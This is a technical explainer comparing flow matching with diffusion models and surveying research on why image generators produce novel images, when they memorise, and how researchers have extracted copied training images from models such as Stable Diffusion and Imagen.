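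*Straighten Viscous Rectified Flow via Noise Optimization* (2025) attributes part of reflow's success to the fixed pairs, which let the second model learn from existing paths. It also warns that a small collection of generated pairs may represent the data distribution poorly. The second model trains on the first model's outputs, so if the first model generates a near-copy of a training image, that copy can become a training example for the second, even though the second model never sees the original dataset.

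### Differences that remain in practice

The standard diffusion and flow-matching losses weight noise levels differently. An error in the predicted noise becomes 1/λ times as large when expressed as a velocity, so the flow-matching loss weights squared noise errors by 1/λ². This weight is 100 at λ = 0.1 and 1.2 at λ = 0.9. The mix of training examples also differs. On Ho and colleagues' diffusion schedule, about 74% of examples contain more noise than image, compared with half when λ is uniform.

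If we combine both effects and set the two losses equal at λ = 0.5, plain flow matching gives noise errors about 11 times as much weight as Ho and colleagues' loss does at λ = 0.1, and about 0.6 times as much at λ = 0.9. Flow matching therefore puts more emphasis on very noisy samples, where the overall composition of an image is still undecided. These figures apply only to the plain versions, which developers often change. According to Mirafzali and Marinescu, the large rectified-flow image generators described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* were trained with λ chosen unevenly.

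Flow models usually sample deterministically, but if the starting distribution is Gaussian, a developer can add noise during sampling without retraining, as with a diffusion model. Inversion works as it does with DDIM and has the same kind of error when the steps are long. Liu and colleagues note that their training loss treats the forward and backward directions equally.

Flow matching also works without Gaussian noise. Liu and colleagues used the same algorithm as for generation to train a flow from photographs of human faces to photographs of cat faces. They had no matched pairs of people and cats, so they paired images drawn at random from each collection. The equivalence between flow matching and ordinary diffusion does not cover such models.

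Developers can also choose which noise vector to pair with each data sample. Minibatch optimal transport pairs them within each training batch so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. Mirafzali and Marinescu say that this gives straighter flows and less variable training targets. Unlike reflow, it does not need a trained model first.

Few-step sampling has become a research field of its own, in which several methods learn a whole jump along a path instead of the velocity at one point. MeanFlow, introduced in 2025, trains a network to predict the average velocity u between the current data share λ and a later one r. In the two-point example, the average velocity from the starting noise of 0.376 to clean data is 0.624, so a single step gives exactly +1 even though the path is curved. The training target comes from the identity

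u = v + (r − λ)·du/dλ

where du/dλ is the rate at which u changes along the path while r stays fixed. The network can use x − ε in place of the unknown v, as in ordinary flow matching. Mirafzali and Marinescu report that a 2026 version reached an FID of 1.72 (lower is better) in one step on ImageNet, at 256 × 256 pixels. Diffusion has similar methods. Consistency models, for example, learn to jump from any point on a deterministic diffusion path to its end, so few-step sampling is no longer a clear advantage of flow models.

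### Flow matching and diffusion bridges

The choice of method can matter a lot when generation starts from an image instead of noise. A diffusion bridge is a random process with both ends fixed, for instance at a damaged photograph and its original. *Denoising Diffusion Bridge Models* (2023) showed that rectified flow is the limit of such a bridge as its noise shrinks to zero.

*Diffusion Bridge or Flow Matching?* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on repairing 256 × 256 pixel photographs of faces, using the same type of transformer for both. The table shows some of the results. SSIM measures how closely the structure of a repaired image matches the original, and higher is better.

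| Task | FID, flow | FID, bridge | SSIM, flow | SSIM, bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a 64 × 64 hole | 5.13 | 5.11 | 0.840 | 0.813 |
| Filling a 128 × 128 hole | 17.84 | 7.71 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Fourfold enlargement | 11.61 | 8.50 | 0.789 | 0.762 |
| Removing heavy blur | 38.18 | 19.03 | 0.683 | 0.661 |
| Removing noise | 16.04 | 10.16 | 0.760 | 0.757 |

The two methods had almost the same FID when filling small holes, but when a hole covered a quarter of the picture, the flow model's FID was more than twice as high. The flow model still had the better SSIM in every task, so its repairs were structurally closer to the originals even where, as a group, they looked less like real photographs. It also took less time to train and run.

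Zhu and colleagues then trained both models to fill holes using between 500 and 27,000 images. Both got worse with less data, but the flow model's FID rose much faster. They explain this with a theorem about optimal transport that requires a continuous distribution, which a finite training set does not provide. This explanation is less convincing than the measurement, because the set of 27,000 images is also finite. To explain the results for large holes, they point to a term in the bridge equation that pulls samples towards their target and lowers a mathematical penalty on the path.

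The flow's lack of randomness may be a simpler explanation for the results on large holes. Many different faces could fill a large hole, but a deterministic flow that starts from the damaged image can return only one. If it tends to blend the possibilities, the result would be close to the original on average but too smooth to look real, which fits the pattern in the table. A test with equal randomness in both samplers would help separate these explanations. For now, the results favour bridges for difficult repairs and small datasets, and flow matching where speed matters more.

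### Differences and related security questions

The table lists the usual settings for each family. Developers can use most of them in either family, so a security test should record a model's settings as well as its name.

| Design choice | Usual diffusion model | Usual flow model | Security question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training emphasis | Equal weight on noise errors at every step | More weight on very noisy samples | At which noise levels is a training item easiest to recognise? |
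| Network output | Noise | Velocity | Does an attack still work after conversion to the other output? |
| Sampling | Random or deterministic | Deterministic | How accurately can someone recover an image's starting noise? |
| Starting point | Gaussian noise | Gaussian noise or other data | Can an attacker control the result through the starting point? |
| Pairing of noise and data | Independent | Independent, matched in batches or fixed by reflow | Can copied images pass from one model to the next? |
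| Number of steps | Tens to 1,000 | Tens, or one to a few after special training | How many intermediate results can an attacker observe or a safeguard correct? |

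## Why do these models make new images instead of repeating their training set?

A diffusion or flow model that minimised its training loss exactly would generate only copies of its training images. Real models mostly generate new ones because training stops short of that minimum. Researchers agree on this but disagree about what stops a network from reaching the minimum and why it then produces sensible pictures.

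### The best possible velocity field

On a training set of n images, x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽ⁿ⁾, the average velocity that flow matching aims for becomes a sum of n terms. Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, give the formula for rectified flow:

v*(x_λ, λ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (x⁽ⁱ⁾ − x_λ)/(1 − λ)

wᵢ = exp(−‖x_λ − λx⁽ⁱ⁾‖² / (2(1 − λ)²)) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x_λ − λx⁽ʲ⁾‖² / (2(1 − λ)²))

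The factor (x⁽ⁱ⁾ − x_λ)/(1 − λ) is the velocity of the straight line from the current sample to training image i.

The weight wᵢ is the probability that x_λ is a noisy version of image i. If it is, the noise was (x_λ − λx⁽ⁱ⁾)/(1 − λ), and the exponential is the Gaussian density of that noise, up to a constant factor. The denominator makes the weights add up to one, and this form of weighting is called a softmax. In the earlier two-point example, the weights were 90.2% and 9.8%.

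As λ approaches 1, the factor (1 − λ)² shrinks and small differences in distance have a growing effect, until the nearest training image has almost all the weight. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes this as positive feedback. If a sample is slightly closer to one image, that image gets more weight, which pulls the sample closer and raises the weight again. The velocity also grows without limit as λ approaches 1, everywhere except at the training images, so the paths end on training images. The same holds for the equivalent diffusion models.

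### Noisy training targets are not the cause

The training target x − ε equals v* only on average. One hypothesis was that the network produces new images because this randomness prevents it from learning v*.

Bertrand and colleagues first measured how random the targets are. They drew 256 pairs of noise and CIFAR-10 images and compared the direction of x − ε with that of v* at the same point. The two directions nearly matched before λ reached 0.2, so the target is hardly random for most of the path.

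The randomness matters less for images than two-dimensional toy examples had made it seem, because images have many more dimensions. Suppose two images of 3,072 numbers each, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, differ by a root-mean-square of 0.5 per number, and a noisy sample came from the first. The typical odds in favour of the first image are about 3 to 1 at λ = 0.05, 115 to 1 at 0.1 and 26 billion to 1 at 0.2. For points with only two coordinates and the same difference per coordinate, the odds at 0.2 are still almost even.

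In a second test, the researchers trained networks on nearly exact targets, replacing x − ε with a weighted average over up to 1,000 training images, always including the one used to make the noisy sample. On CIFAR-10 and on 64 × 64 pixel faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, FID did not get worse, and it improved slightly as the average covered more images. FID does not detect copying, so the measurement of the targets is stronger evidence about novelty.

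### Where the network fails to fit the exact field

Bertrand and colleagues then trained a 34-million-parameter network on sets of 10 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. With 10 images, it matched v* closely and had a very poor FID against test images. It matched v* less closely as the training set grew, and from about 3,000 images onwards its outputs were clearly further from their nearest training images. The model trained on 1,000 images had a low FID against the test set even though it was copying training images.

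The errors were largest around λ = 0.15 and close to λ = 1. To find out which errors mattered, the researchers built a hybrid sampler that follows the exact field v* up to a chosen λ and then switches to the trained network. They ran it from 256 starting noises and measured how much each result resembled its nearest training image.

When generation followed the exact field, v*, up to λ = 0.2 and then switched to the network, the images were as new as those from the network alone. Switching later brought them closer to the training set. With a switch at about λ = 0.4 or later, the result was almost identical to the training image that v* alone would have reached, even though the network determined up to 60% of the path.

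The errors near λ = 1 cannot explain why the images are new, because the image is already settled by then. The peak at λ = 0.15 does not seem essential, since the exact field can replace the network there without making the model copy training images. The network's behaviour between about λ = 0.2 and 0.4 matters most.

*Selective underfitting* is a more specific version of this explanation. Noisy versions of an image at a given noise level lie in a thin shell, because high-dimensional Gaussian vectors have almost the same length. Networks train only on examples inside these shells. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that networks approach the exact score inside the shells but depart from it outside them, and that sampling leaves the shells after a few steps.

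This partly conflicts with Bertrand and colleagues' finding that the network's errors grew as the training set got larger. They measured those errors on noisy training images, which lie inside the shells. They did not determine what the network learns away from those points, so novelty could still arise there.

### Two timescales in training

A network may fail to fit the exact field because it lacks capacity or because it has not trained for long enough. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities by following models through very long training runs. They trained a U-Net with 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces, each 32 × 32 pixels. At regular intervals they generated 10,000 images and counted the copies. A generated image counted as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less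 than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

Good samples appeared after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, so it started later for larger sets. A developer can stop training between these two points and have a model that generates good images without copying. The table shows this interval for several set sizes, calculated from the two figures.

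| Training images | Good samples from step | Copying begins near step | Safe window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100,000 | 77,000 | None |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,000 | 207,000 steps |
| 8,192 | 100,000 | 2,458,000 | 2,358,000 steps |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9,830,000 | 9,730,000 steps |

With eight times as many training images, the window is about 11 times as long, because its start does not move. By the same calculation, the window shrinks to nothing at about 330 images. One model trained on 1,024 images produced no copies after 190,000 steps, but after 1.62 million steps 47.2% of its outputs were copies.

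The delay before memorisation comes from the shape of the exact score, which has a smooth part that depends on the general distribution of faces and a jagged part that depends on the particular training images. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) describes the jagged part at low noise as a small, steep region around each training image, where the score points towards that image. With n training images, each region contributes only about 1/n of the training loss, which gives an intuitive reason why the time needed to learn it is proportional to n.

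Bonnaire and colleagues derived the same pattern in a simplified two-layer network, where the first layer has fixed random weights and training changes only the second. Gradient descent then splits into independent directions, whose learning speeds form two separate groups. Learning along the fast directions improves the fit to both training and test data, at a rate that does not depend on n, the number of training images. Learning along the slow directions improves only the fit to the training data, and takes time proportional to n if the network has far more parameters than there are images.

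The number of times the network trains on each image does not by itself explain why copying starts later with larger training sets. Repetition was a plausible explanation because, at 512 images per step, 300 steps per training image amount to about 154,000 repetitions of each image, whatever the size of the set. To test it, the researchers used the whole training set at every step, so that after a given number of steps every image had been repeated equally often in small and large sets. Copying still began later in the larger sets.

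Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, confirmed the linear delay for rectified flow on CIFAR-10. However, using more images per step made overfitting begin after proportionally fewer steps, so it began once the model had seen each image a fixed number of times. The difference from the face experiments may be due to the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. Marion and Wu used Adam, which rescales each update, while the face experiments used stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Bonnaire and colleagues also tried Adam on synthetic data and found the same two timescales after far fewer steps. The figure of 300 steps per image is therefore specific to one set-up, and only the delay's proportionality to the number of training images is likely to hold in others.

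Network size affects the timing too. In the face experiments, doubling the width of the U-Net halved both the time it took to learn to produce good images and the time before it began to copy. Marion and Wu also found that larger models started to memorise earlier but reached better quality before memorisation began.

Models also start to overfit before they start to copy. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the training and test losses separated some time before copies appeared. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) notes that a model can overfit its training objective while still generating new samples. A model that never produces a copy may therefore still reveal which images it was trained on.

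### What the network learns before it copies

Slow learning explains why a model doesn't copy its training images, but a network that has failed to learn the exact field could just as well produce noise. The architectural explanations are attempts to explain why it produces coherent images, such as faces, instead.

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of U-Nets on separate sets of 80 × 80-pixel CelebA faces, with duplicates removed. They generated images from both networks using the same starting noise. With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced images from its own set. With 1,000, the results resembled training images but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that matched nothing in either training set. Chance cannot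 explain this agreement, so both networks must have learned something about faces in general.

To describe what they had learned, the researchers examined how a trained network responds to small changes in a noisy image x_t. Around any such image, the network acts roughly like a filter:

x̂ = Σₖ cₖ ⟨x_t, eₖ⟩ eₖ

The eₖ are patterns that together can represent any image, and ⟨x_t, eₖ⟩ measures how much of pattern k the noisy image contains. The factor cₖ is near 1 for patterns that the network keeps and near 0 for those it removes as noise. The patterns it keeps are waves that follow the contours of the picture and fill its smooth areas. The researchers call them a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. Few such patterns are enough to represent a photograph, so a network that favours them removes much of the noise but little of the picture.

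Two tests suggest that the networks favour these patterns even when the data do not require them. In one, the images showed disks that varied in only five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, disk brightness and background brightness. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would keep just five patterns, but the trained network also kept wave patterns along the edge of the disk and in the background. In the other, the researchers shuffled the pixels of every face image in the same random way. The images still contained the same information, but the network denoised them much worse.

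Kamb and Ganguli attribute the novelty of generated images to two properties of convolutional networks. A convolution computes each output pixel from a limited neighbourhood, and it applies the same rule everywhere in the image. Under both constraints, the best a network can do is apply the softmax formula separately to each pixel. The weights depend on how closely that pixel's neighbourhood matches patches from anywhere in any training image. Distant parts of the picture can therefore come to match patches from different images, which produces a mosaic.

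The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A model that follows the exact field returns only those two. A model with 3 × 3 pixel neighbourhoods can return any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 patch around it. Vertical stripes, for instance, are possible only if they are at least two pixels wide. The number of possible pictures grows exponentially with image size.

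The theory also predicts individual outputs. Kamb and Ganguli adjusted only the neighbourhood size at each noise level, then compared the formula's images with those that trained networks generated from the same noise. For the best-matching network on each of four small-image datasets, the median r² (the share of variation that the prediction explains) was between 0.94 and 0.96. The formula reproduced the networks' errors too, such as trousers with three legs. Late in sampling the neighbourhoods are less than about five pixels wide, so nothing keeps the number of legs consistent across the image.

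The fit is weaker for networks with attention, which connects distant parts of an image. On CIFAR-10, the median r² fell to 0.77 for a U-Net with attention, still well above the 0.48 for the exact score. In many of these images, the network seemed to have turned the predicted mosaic into a more coherent object.

### Architecture or data?

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, agree that local neighbourhoods are central but dispute that convolution is the source. They calculated the best possible linear denoiser, which computes every output pixel as a weighted sum of input pixels. Nothing in its design requires it to favour nearby pixels, but it still relies mainly on them because neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated. On specialised datasets with other correlations, the neighbourhoods looked very different.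 A formula based on these correlations also matched trained networks better than earlier hand-designed formulas did.

The similarity between different networks supports this view. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) points out that image models with different architectures and training procedures often produce nearly the same picture from the same noise. If convolution were the main cause, networks without it should behave differently. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) does report one such difference. It finds further evidence for harmonic patterns in convolutional U-Nets, but diffusion transformers do not appear to favour them. Many newer generators are transformers, so the harmonic explanation may not apply to them in its original form.

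The experiment with rearranged pixels does not settle whether architecture creates the local behaviour. Rearranging moves correlated pixels far apart, where a convolutional network has difficulty combining them, so the network's poor performance shows only that architecture limits which correlations it can use. A more decisive test would train a transformer with no built-in preference for nearby pixels on both the original and the rearranged faces, and compare the neighbourhoods it learns from each.

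### How training time and architecture fit together

The architectural and time-based explanations mostly cover different things. Training time determines when copying starts, while the architecture and the data determine what the model generates before then. Favero and colleagues observed both effects when they trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and generated images from the same noise throughout training. The models produced nearly identical faces until memorisation began, and then each model's images grew closer to its own training set.

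The explanations conflict on whether a model would copy if training never stopped. A network restricted to small neighbourhoods of an image cannot represent the exact field, so Kamb and Ganguli's formula predicts new images however long training lasts. But Favero and colleagues trained U-Nets with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, and by the end the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for the smaller ones. These U-Nets contain attention, and even without it a U-Net can combine information from the whole image. So locality seems to be a tendency that long training can overcome in such networks, and a firm limit only in networks with a restricted field of view.

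A network's capacity must limit how many images it can memorise. Bonnaire and colleagues expect that above a certain number of training images, which depends on the network and the data, a model cannot represent the exact score and never copies, even with unlimited training. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained the two networks on 100,000 faces for 1,000 passes through the data. Their results don't show whether the networks were above this limit or whether training stopped too early for them to copy.

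### Do these results apply to large systems?

Most of this evidence comes from images between 32 and 80 pixels across, generated without text prompts. Favero and colleagues came closest to testing a commercial-scale design. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a small set of web images and again found that the training time before copying began grew in proportion to the size of the set.

Marion and Wu argue that this proportionality largely explains why large models rarely copy, because reaching the memorisation stage would take longer than any reasonable training run. At 300 steps per image, a billion images would need 300 billion steps. Faster optimisers and wider networks would reduce this number, but they would have to reduce it by a factor of 300,000 for a run of a million steps to reach that stage. Marion and Wu say they do not know whether all their findings hold at larger scale.

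The argument is convincing for a typical image in a very large training set, but weaker for duplicated images and small training sets. An image that appears a thousand times contributes a thousand times as much to the loss. This is consistent with the near-copies of repeated images that researchers have extracted from large models. The test for copies in the face experiments would miss these, because a copy of a duplicated image is equally close to its two nearest training images. The argument also doesn't cover fine-tuning on a few dozen pictures, because the safe window may be short or absent for so small a set.

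## Which training images can be reproduced, and how often?

A model trained on a very large collection rarely copies a typical image but can reproduce particular ones almost exactly. Researchers have recovered photographs of people, product pictures and company logos from diffusion models. They mostly looked for images that appear many times in the training data, so their results are better evidence of which images are at risk than of how often ordinary users receive a copy.

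### What counts as a copy

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, gave a definition of extraction that later studies build on. A training image x is extractable if a practical procedure, which may not use x itself, can get the model to generate an image x̂ that is close to it:

d(x, x̂) = √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / n) ≤ δ

Here n is the number of colour values in the image. Each value runs from 0 to 1, so d is roughly the typical difference per value. The procedure may use the image's caption. For large images the researchers set the threshold δ at 0.15. By comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

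Plain pixel distance can mislead because it can be small between unrelated images and large between images of the same person. Two unrelated photographs of a blue sky are close together because nearly all their pixels have similar colours. When Nasr and colleagues tried a strict distance threshold of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, nearly all the apparent copies were blue skies or green landscapes. Stable Diffusion, however, generated a clearly recognisable portrait of Barack Obama that was more than 0.3 away from even the nearest training images. The portrait doesn't count as extraction, although a model that generates recognisable people can harm their privacy without copying any photograph.

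For CIFAR-10 the researchers therefore used a relative distance:

r = d(x̂, x) / (0.5 × average distance from x̂ to its 50 nearest training images)

A value below 1 means that x is less than half as far from the generated image as those 50 images are on average. One generated sky was only 0.06 from its nearest training image, but it was not a copy, because many other training images were about as close. Another generated picture, which was a copy, was 0.07 from its nearest training image and more than 0.2 from almost all the other training images.

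Many later studies instead use SSCD, a similarity score from a neural network trained to detect copied images. The maximum score is 1, and researchers usually set the cut-off at 0.5 or 0.7.

### What the searches found

Nasr and colleagues searched for reproduced training images in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 890 million parameters and trained on 160 million images. They used CLIP to find near-duplicates in the training set and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images. They generated 500 images from each caption, or 175 million in total. Different starting noises normally lead to different pictures, so they flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 outputs were nearly identical. Plain grey backgrounds made many unrelated outputs look alike, so they cut each picture into 16 tiles and compared pictures by the tiles that differed most.

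A comparison with the training images confirmed 94 copies within the threshold of 0.15. The researchers also inspected 1,000 outputs by eye and found near-copies that the distance rule had missed. The reported total is 109, although the 13 additional copies reported would make it 107. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, 17% showed products for sale and 14% were logos or posters. About a third came with an explicit copyright notice restricting their use.

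The table shows the results of this search and of the same team's other searches.

| Model | Images the search covered | Copies found |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 350,000 most duplicated | 94 (109 with visual inspection) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10,000 most unusual | 0 |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 |
| 16 small CIFAR-10 models | Whole training set, compared with about 1.05 million generated images | 1,280 |

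None of these figures is an overall copying rate. The main Stable Diffusion search covered the captions of about 0.2% of the training images, chosen because they were the most likely to produce copies. It also used the exact training captions, which most users would never type. But it would have missed any image that turned up in fewer than 10 of 500 attempts, so the number of extractable images could be well above 109, even if copies are very rare in ordinary use.

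Imagen, a Google image generator with 2 billion parameters, reproduced training images at a rate of 23 in 1,000, compared with about 1 in 3,700 for Stable Diffusion. Much of this gap could come from the choice of captions, because the Imagen search covered only the top 1,000 duplicates. The tests on unusual images are a fairer comparison, and Imagen copied more in those too. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to its larger capacity and to longer training on a smaller dataset.

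In the CIFAR-10 search, the researchers compared every output with the training set, so it was a measurement rather than an attack. They trained each of the 16 models on a random half of the data and generated 65,536 images from each. The 1,280 training images that were copied make up about 2.6% of the training set. Each is counted only once, so the figure doesn't show what share of the outputs were copies. In the same study, diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as GANs.

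The number of prompts found to reproduce a training image depends heavily on how strictly researchers define a copy. In 2023, Ryan Webster published 500 prompts that seemed to make Stable Diffusion copy training images. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, generated 20 images for each of the 446 prompts whose training image they could obtain. For 135 of these prompts, at least one generated image had an SSCD similarity score above 0.7 with the training image. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, looked for prompts that give a near-identical copy whatever the starting noise, and only 86 of the original 500 were labelled as doing so.

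All these searches depend on captions or on access to the training set. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, avoided both requirements by repeatedly adding a controlled amount of noise to an image and removing it without a prompt. With too little noise, the process settled on blank images or simple patterns. With more noise, it produced logos and web-page templates, and with more still, detailed scenes that persisted for thousands of cycles.

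In one run of 10,000 cycles on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an unrelated photograph turned into a room with a yellow chair, stayed that way for over 2,000 cycles, and later became a scene with a white couch. Online shops use both rooms as templates, pasting in different artworks. These cases are convincing because an earlier study had already traced the same two scenes to duplicated training images. The method requires control over the sampler, so it would not work through a service that accepts only prompts. The result still shows that a developer can't rule out copying by testing captions alone.

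### Repetition and variety in the training set

Repetition is the best-established cause of copying. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, though 100 copies make up less than one in a million of its images. The researchers caution that they searched for duplicates, so this pattern partly reflects their method.

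Whether a model reproduces a training image also depends on the other images in the training set. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching*, tested this on small flow models that generate 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 pictures from a category label, such as "dog". They chose a few target images, repeated them a fixed number of times and varied only the other images in the same category. The extraction rate is the share of targets that the model copied at least once in 2,000 generated images per category.

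| Other images in the category | Training examples they supply | Targets extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 25 images, each used once | 25 | 86.0% |
| 25 images, each repeated 16 times | 400 | 80.7% |
| 400 different images | 400 | 18.0% |

Adding more copies of the same 25 images made little difference to extraction, but replacing them with different images cut it by more than three quarters. The number of times an image appears is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will copy it. In another set of runs, each target appeared four times and the training set stayed the same size. Increasing the number of different images in the category from 25 to 400 lowered the extraction rate from 100% to 6.7%.

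Part of the difference may come from slower learning. The researchers took these measurements after 10,000 training steps, when only 56.6% of the pictures from the model with 400 different images matched their category. By 20,000 steps, 80.0% did, compared with 94.0% for the model with repeated images. Over the same period, the extraction rate for the model with different images rose from 18.0% to 30.0%, still far below the 78.0% for the model with repeated images at 20,000 steps. The rise suggests that variety partly delays copying instead of preventing it, which fits the earlier finding that copying starts later in larger training sets.

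Yin and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. They trained two models from the same starting point, with the same other images and the same random noise, and showed the targets to only one of them. Let θ⁺ be the weights of the model that saw the targets and θ⁻ those of the model that did not. The difference Δθ = θ⁺ − θ⁻ is what the targets added. If g is the gradient of the loss on the other images, then

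q = g(θ⁺) − g(θ⁻)

measures how differently those images push on the two models. Training moves weights against the gradient. When q points in the same direction as Δθ, further training on the other images shrinks the difference and erases some of what the model learned from the targets. Varied images have this effect more strongly because their loss rises more steeply in the direction in which the targets move the weights.

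To test whether q causes the change in copying, the researchers swapped it between training runs and left the rest of each run's gradient on the other images unchanged. Using the q of the varied images reduced the share of outputs that copied a target from 2.52% to 1.60% in the model trained with repeated images. The reverse swap raised it from 0.44% to 1.25% in the model trained with varied images. Each swap closed about 40% of the gap between the two models, so q causes part of the difference in these models, but more than half must have other causes.

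Versions of a target image with different brightness, contrast or added pixel noise increased copying about as much as exact repeats did. A filter that removes only identical files would leave these versions in the training set.

### Common or unusual images?

Researchers long expected unusual images to be the most likely to be memorised. Once a model has learned what most images have in common, the unusual ones account for much of the remaining loss, so further training should concentrate on them. Nasr and colleagues found some support for this. The three unusual images they extracted from Imagen each appeared only once in its training set. In their membership tests, the images easiest to identify as training images looked very different from the rest of CIFAR-10.

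Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, found the opposite order. They began with artificial strings of 16 symbols, built by grammar-like rules, some used much more often than others. The training set held 20,000 of the roughly 6.4 billion possible strings. At intervals during training, they generated 100,000 strings and noted when each training string first appeared. Strings built with common rules appeared earlier, even though no string occurred twice in the training set.

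A repeat of the experiment used 10,000 faces from CelebA, each labelled for 40 attributes such as baldness or lipstick. The model copied faces with common combinations of attributes earlier than faces with rare ones.

Copying also began with parts. Before the model reproduced whole strings, it reused fragments of them more often than chance would explain. The researchers estimated the excess as

c = (p − f)/(1 − f)

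where p is the share of generated fragments that occur in the training set, and f is the share expected from a model that samples fairly. If 40% of all valid fragments occur in the training set and 55% of the generated ones do, then c = 0.15/0.6 = 0.25, as if the model copied a quarter of its fragments and sampled the rest fairly. During this phase the model also generated too many common features and too few rare ones. A test that looks only for whole copies would find nothing wrong.

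The two sets of findings probably conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded which training items first appeared in unprompted samples. An unusual face is unlikely to appear there, even if the model could reproduce it well. Nasr and colleagues prompted the model with each unusual image's own caption, which directs it towards that image, and their membership tests examined the image directly without generating anything. An unusual image may therefore rarely appear by chance but be easy to extract with its caption. However, the evidence from Imagen is thin, because the researchers found only three copies in 500 attempts and ran no matching test on ordinary images that appear only once. To settle the question, researchers would need to try extracting common and unusual images from the same model, with and without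 their captions.

The results on variety are consistent with this. Yin and colleagues kept the targets the same and changed the images around them. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues mainly compared items within one training set, but when they compared whole sets, those with more rare items took longer to memorise. Both studies therefore found that varied data delays or reduces copying.

### How a prompt leads to a copy

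A caption can make copying much easier. The exact optimum from the previous section is an average over training images. If only one training image has a particular caption, the average for that caption contains only that image, so the best possible prediction is that image at every noise level. Sharma and Martiniani cite earlier work that found that copying was common in models with text prompts and much rarer in models without them.

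Kim and No studied which part of the prompt matters in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its text encoder always returns 77 vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). A marker follows the last word and repeats to fill any remaining positions. The researchers collected 458 prompts that reliably produce copies, set some vectors to zero and measured how similar the new image was to the original output.

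| Vectors set to zero | SSCD similarity to the original output |
|---|---|
| The first end marker | 0.95 |
| The words of the prompt | 0.42 |
| The filler | 0.07 |
| The first end marker and the filler | 0.04 |

Removing the filler destroyed the copy, while removing the words often left much of it intact. The words still matter because the encoder processes the prompt from left to right, so each later vector can contain information about everything before it. CLIP's training also makes the end marker a summary of the whole sentence. A short prompt therefore gives the denoising network dozens of nearly identical summaries. All the prompts that produced copies in earlier studies were shorter than 40 tokens.

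Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose text encoder uses a different filler, rarely produces exact copies. Kim and No believe the new filler is the main reason. Other researchers credit the removal of duplicates from the training data, and comparing two released models can't separate these causes. Retraining version 1.4 on its original data with only the filler changed would be a proper test, but it would be expensive.

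Kim and colleagues traced how the copy forms from the first denoising step to the last. Their account assumes the best possible predictions and sampling with guidance. If x* is the training image and μ the average of all training images, copying proceeds as follows:

1. At the first step, the input is pure noise. The denoised estimate with the prompt is already close to x*, while the estimate without the prompt is close to μ. With guidance strength w, the combined estimate is about μ + w(x* − μ), which overshoots the training image.
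2. The sampler mixes this estimate into the next noisy sample. The unprompted prediction does not use the prompt, but it does use this sample, so it too begins to move towards x*.
3. At the last step, the remaining error is (x̂_prompt − x*) + (w − 1)(x̂_prompt − x̂_no prompt). The result is a copy if both estimates have reached x*.

In the earlier two-point example, the unprompted estimate starts at the average, 0, and a prompt for +1 gives an estimate of exactly 1. At w = 7.5, the value Kim and colleagues used, the first guided estimate is therefore 7.5. This is harmless if the unprompted estimate later rises to 1, because the guided estimate then falls to 1. If the prompted and unprompted estimates still differed by 0.01 at the end, guidance would add an error of 0.065.

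Measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.4 followed this pattern. For the 135 prompts that led to copies, the prompted estimate started closer to the training image than for the other 311, and moved closer still within the first few steps. The gap between the prompted and unprompted estimates peaked early and then shrank. The gap also shrank for the prompts that led to no copy, and was smaller for them most of the time, so a small gap is not by itself evidence of copying.

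When Bertrand and colleagues' models ran without a prompt, whether they would produce a new image or copy a training image was not determined until some of the picture was visible. But a memorised caption can determine the outcome while the sample is still pure noise.

### Current flow models

Researchers know very little about copying in today's large flow models. Kim and No wrote in 2026 that nobody had systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorisation. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 because most earlier work had used it.

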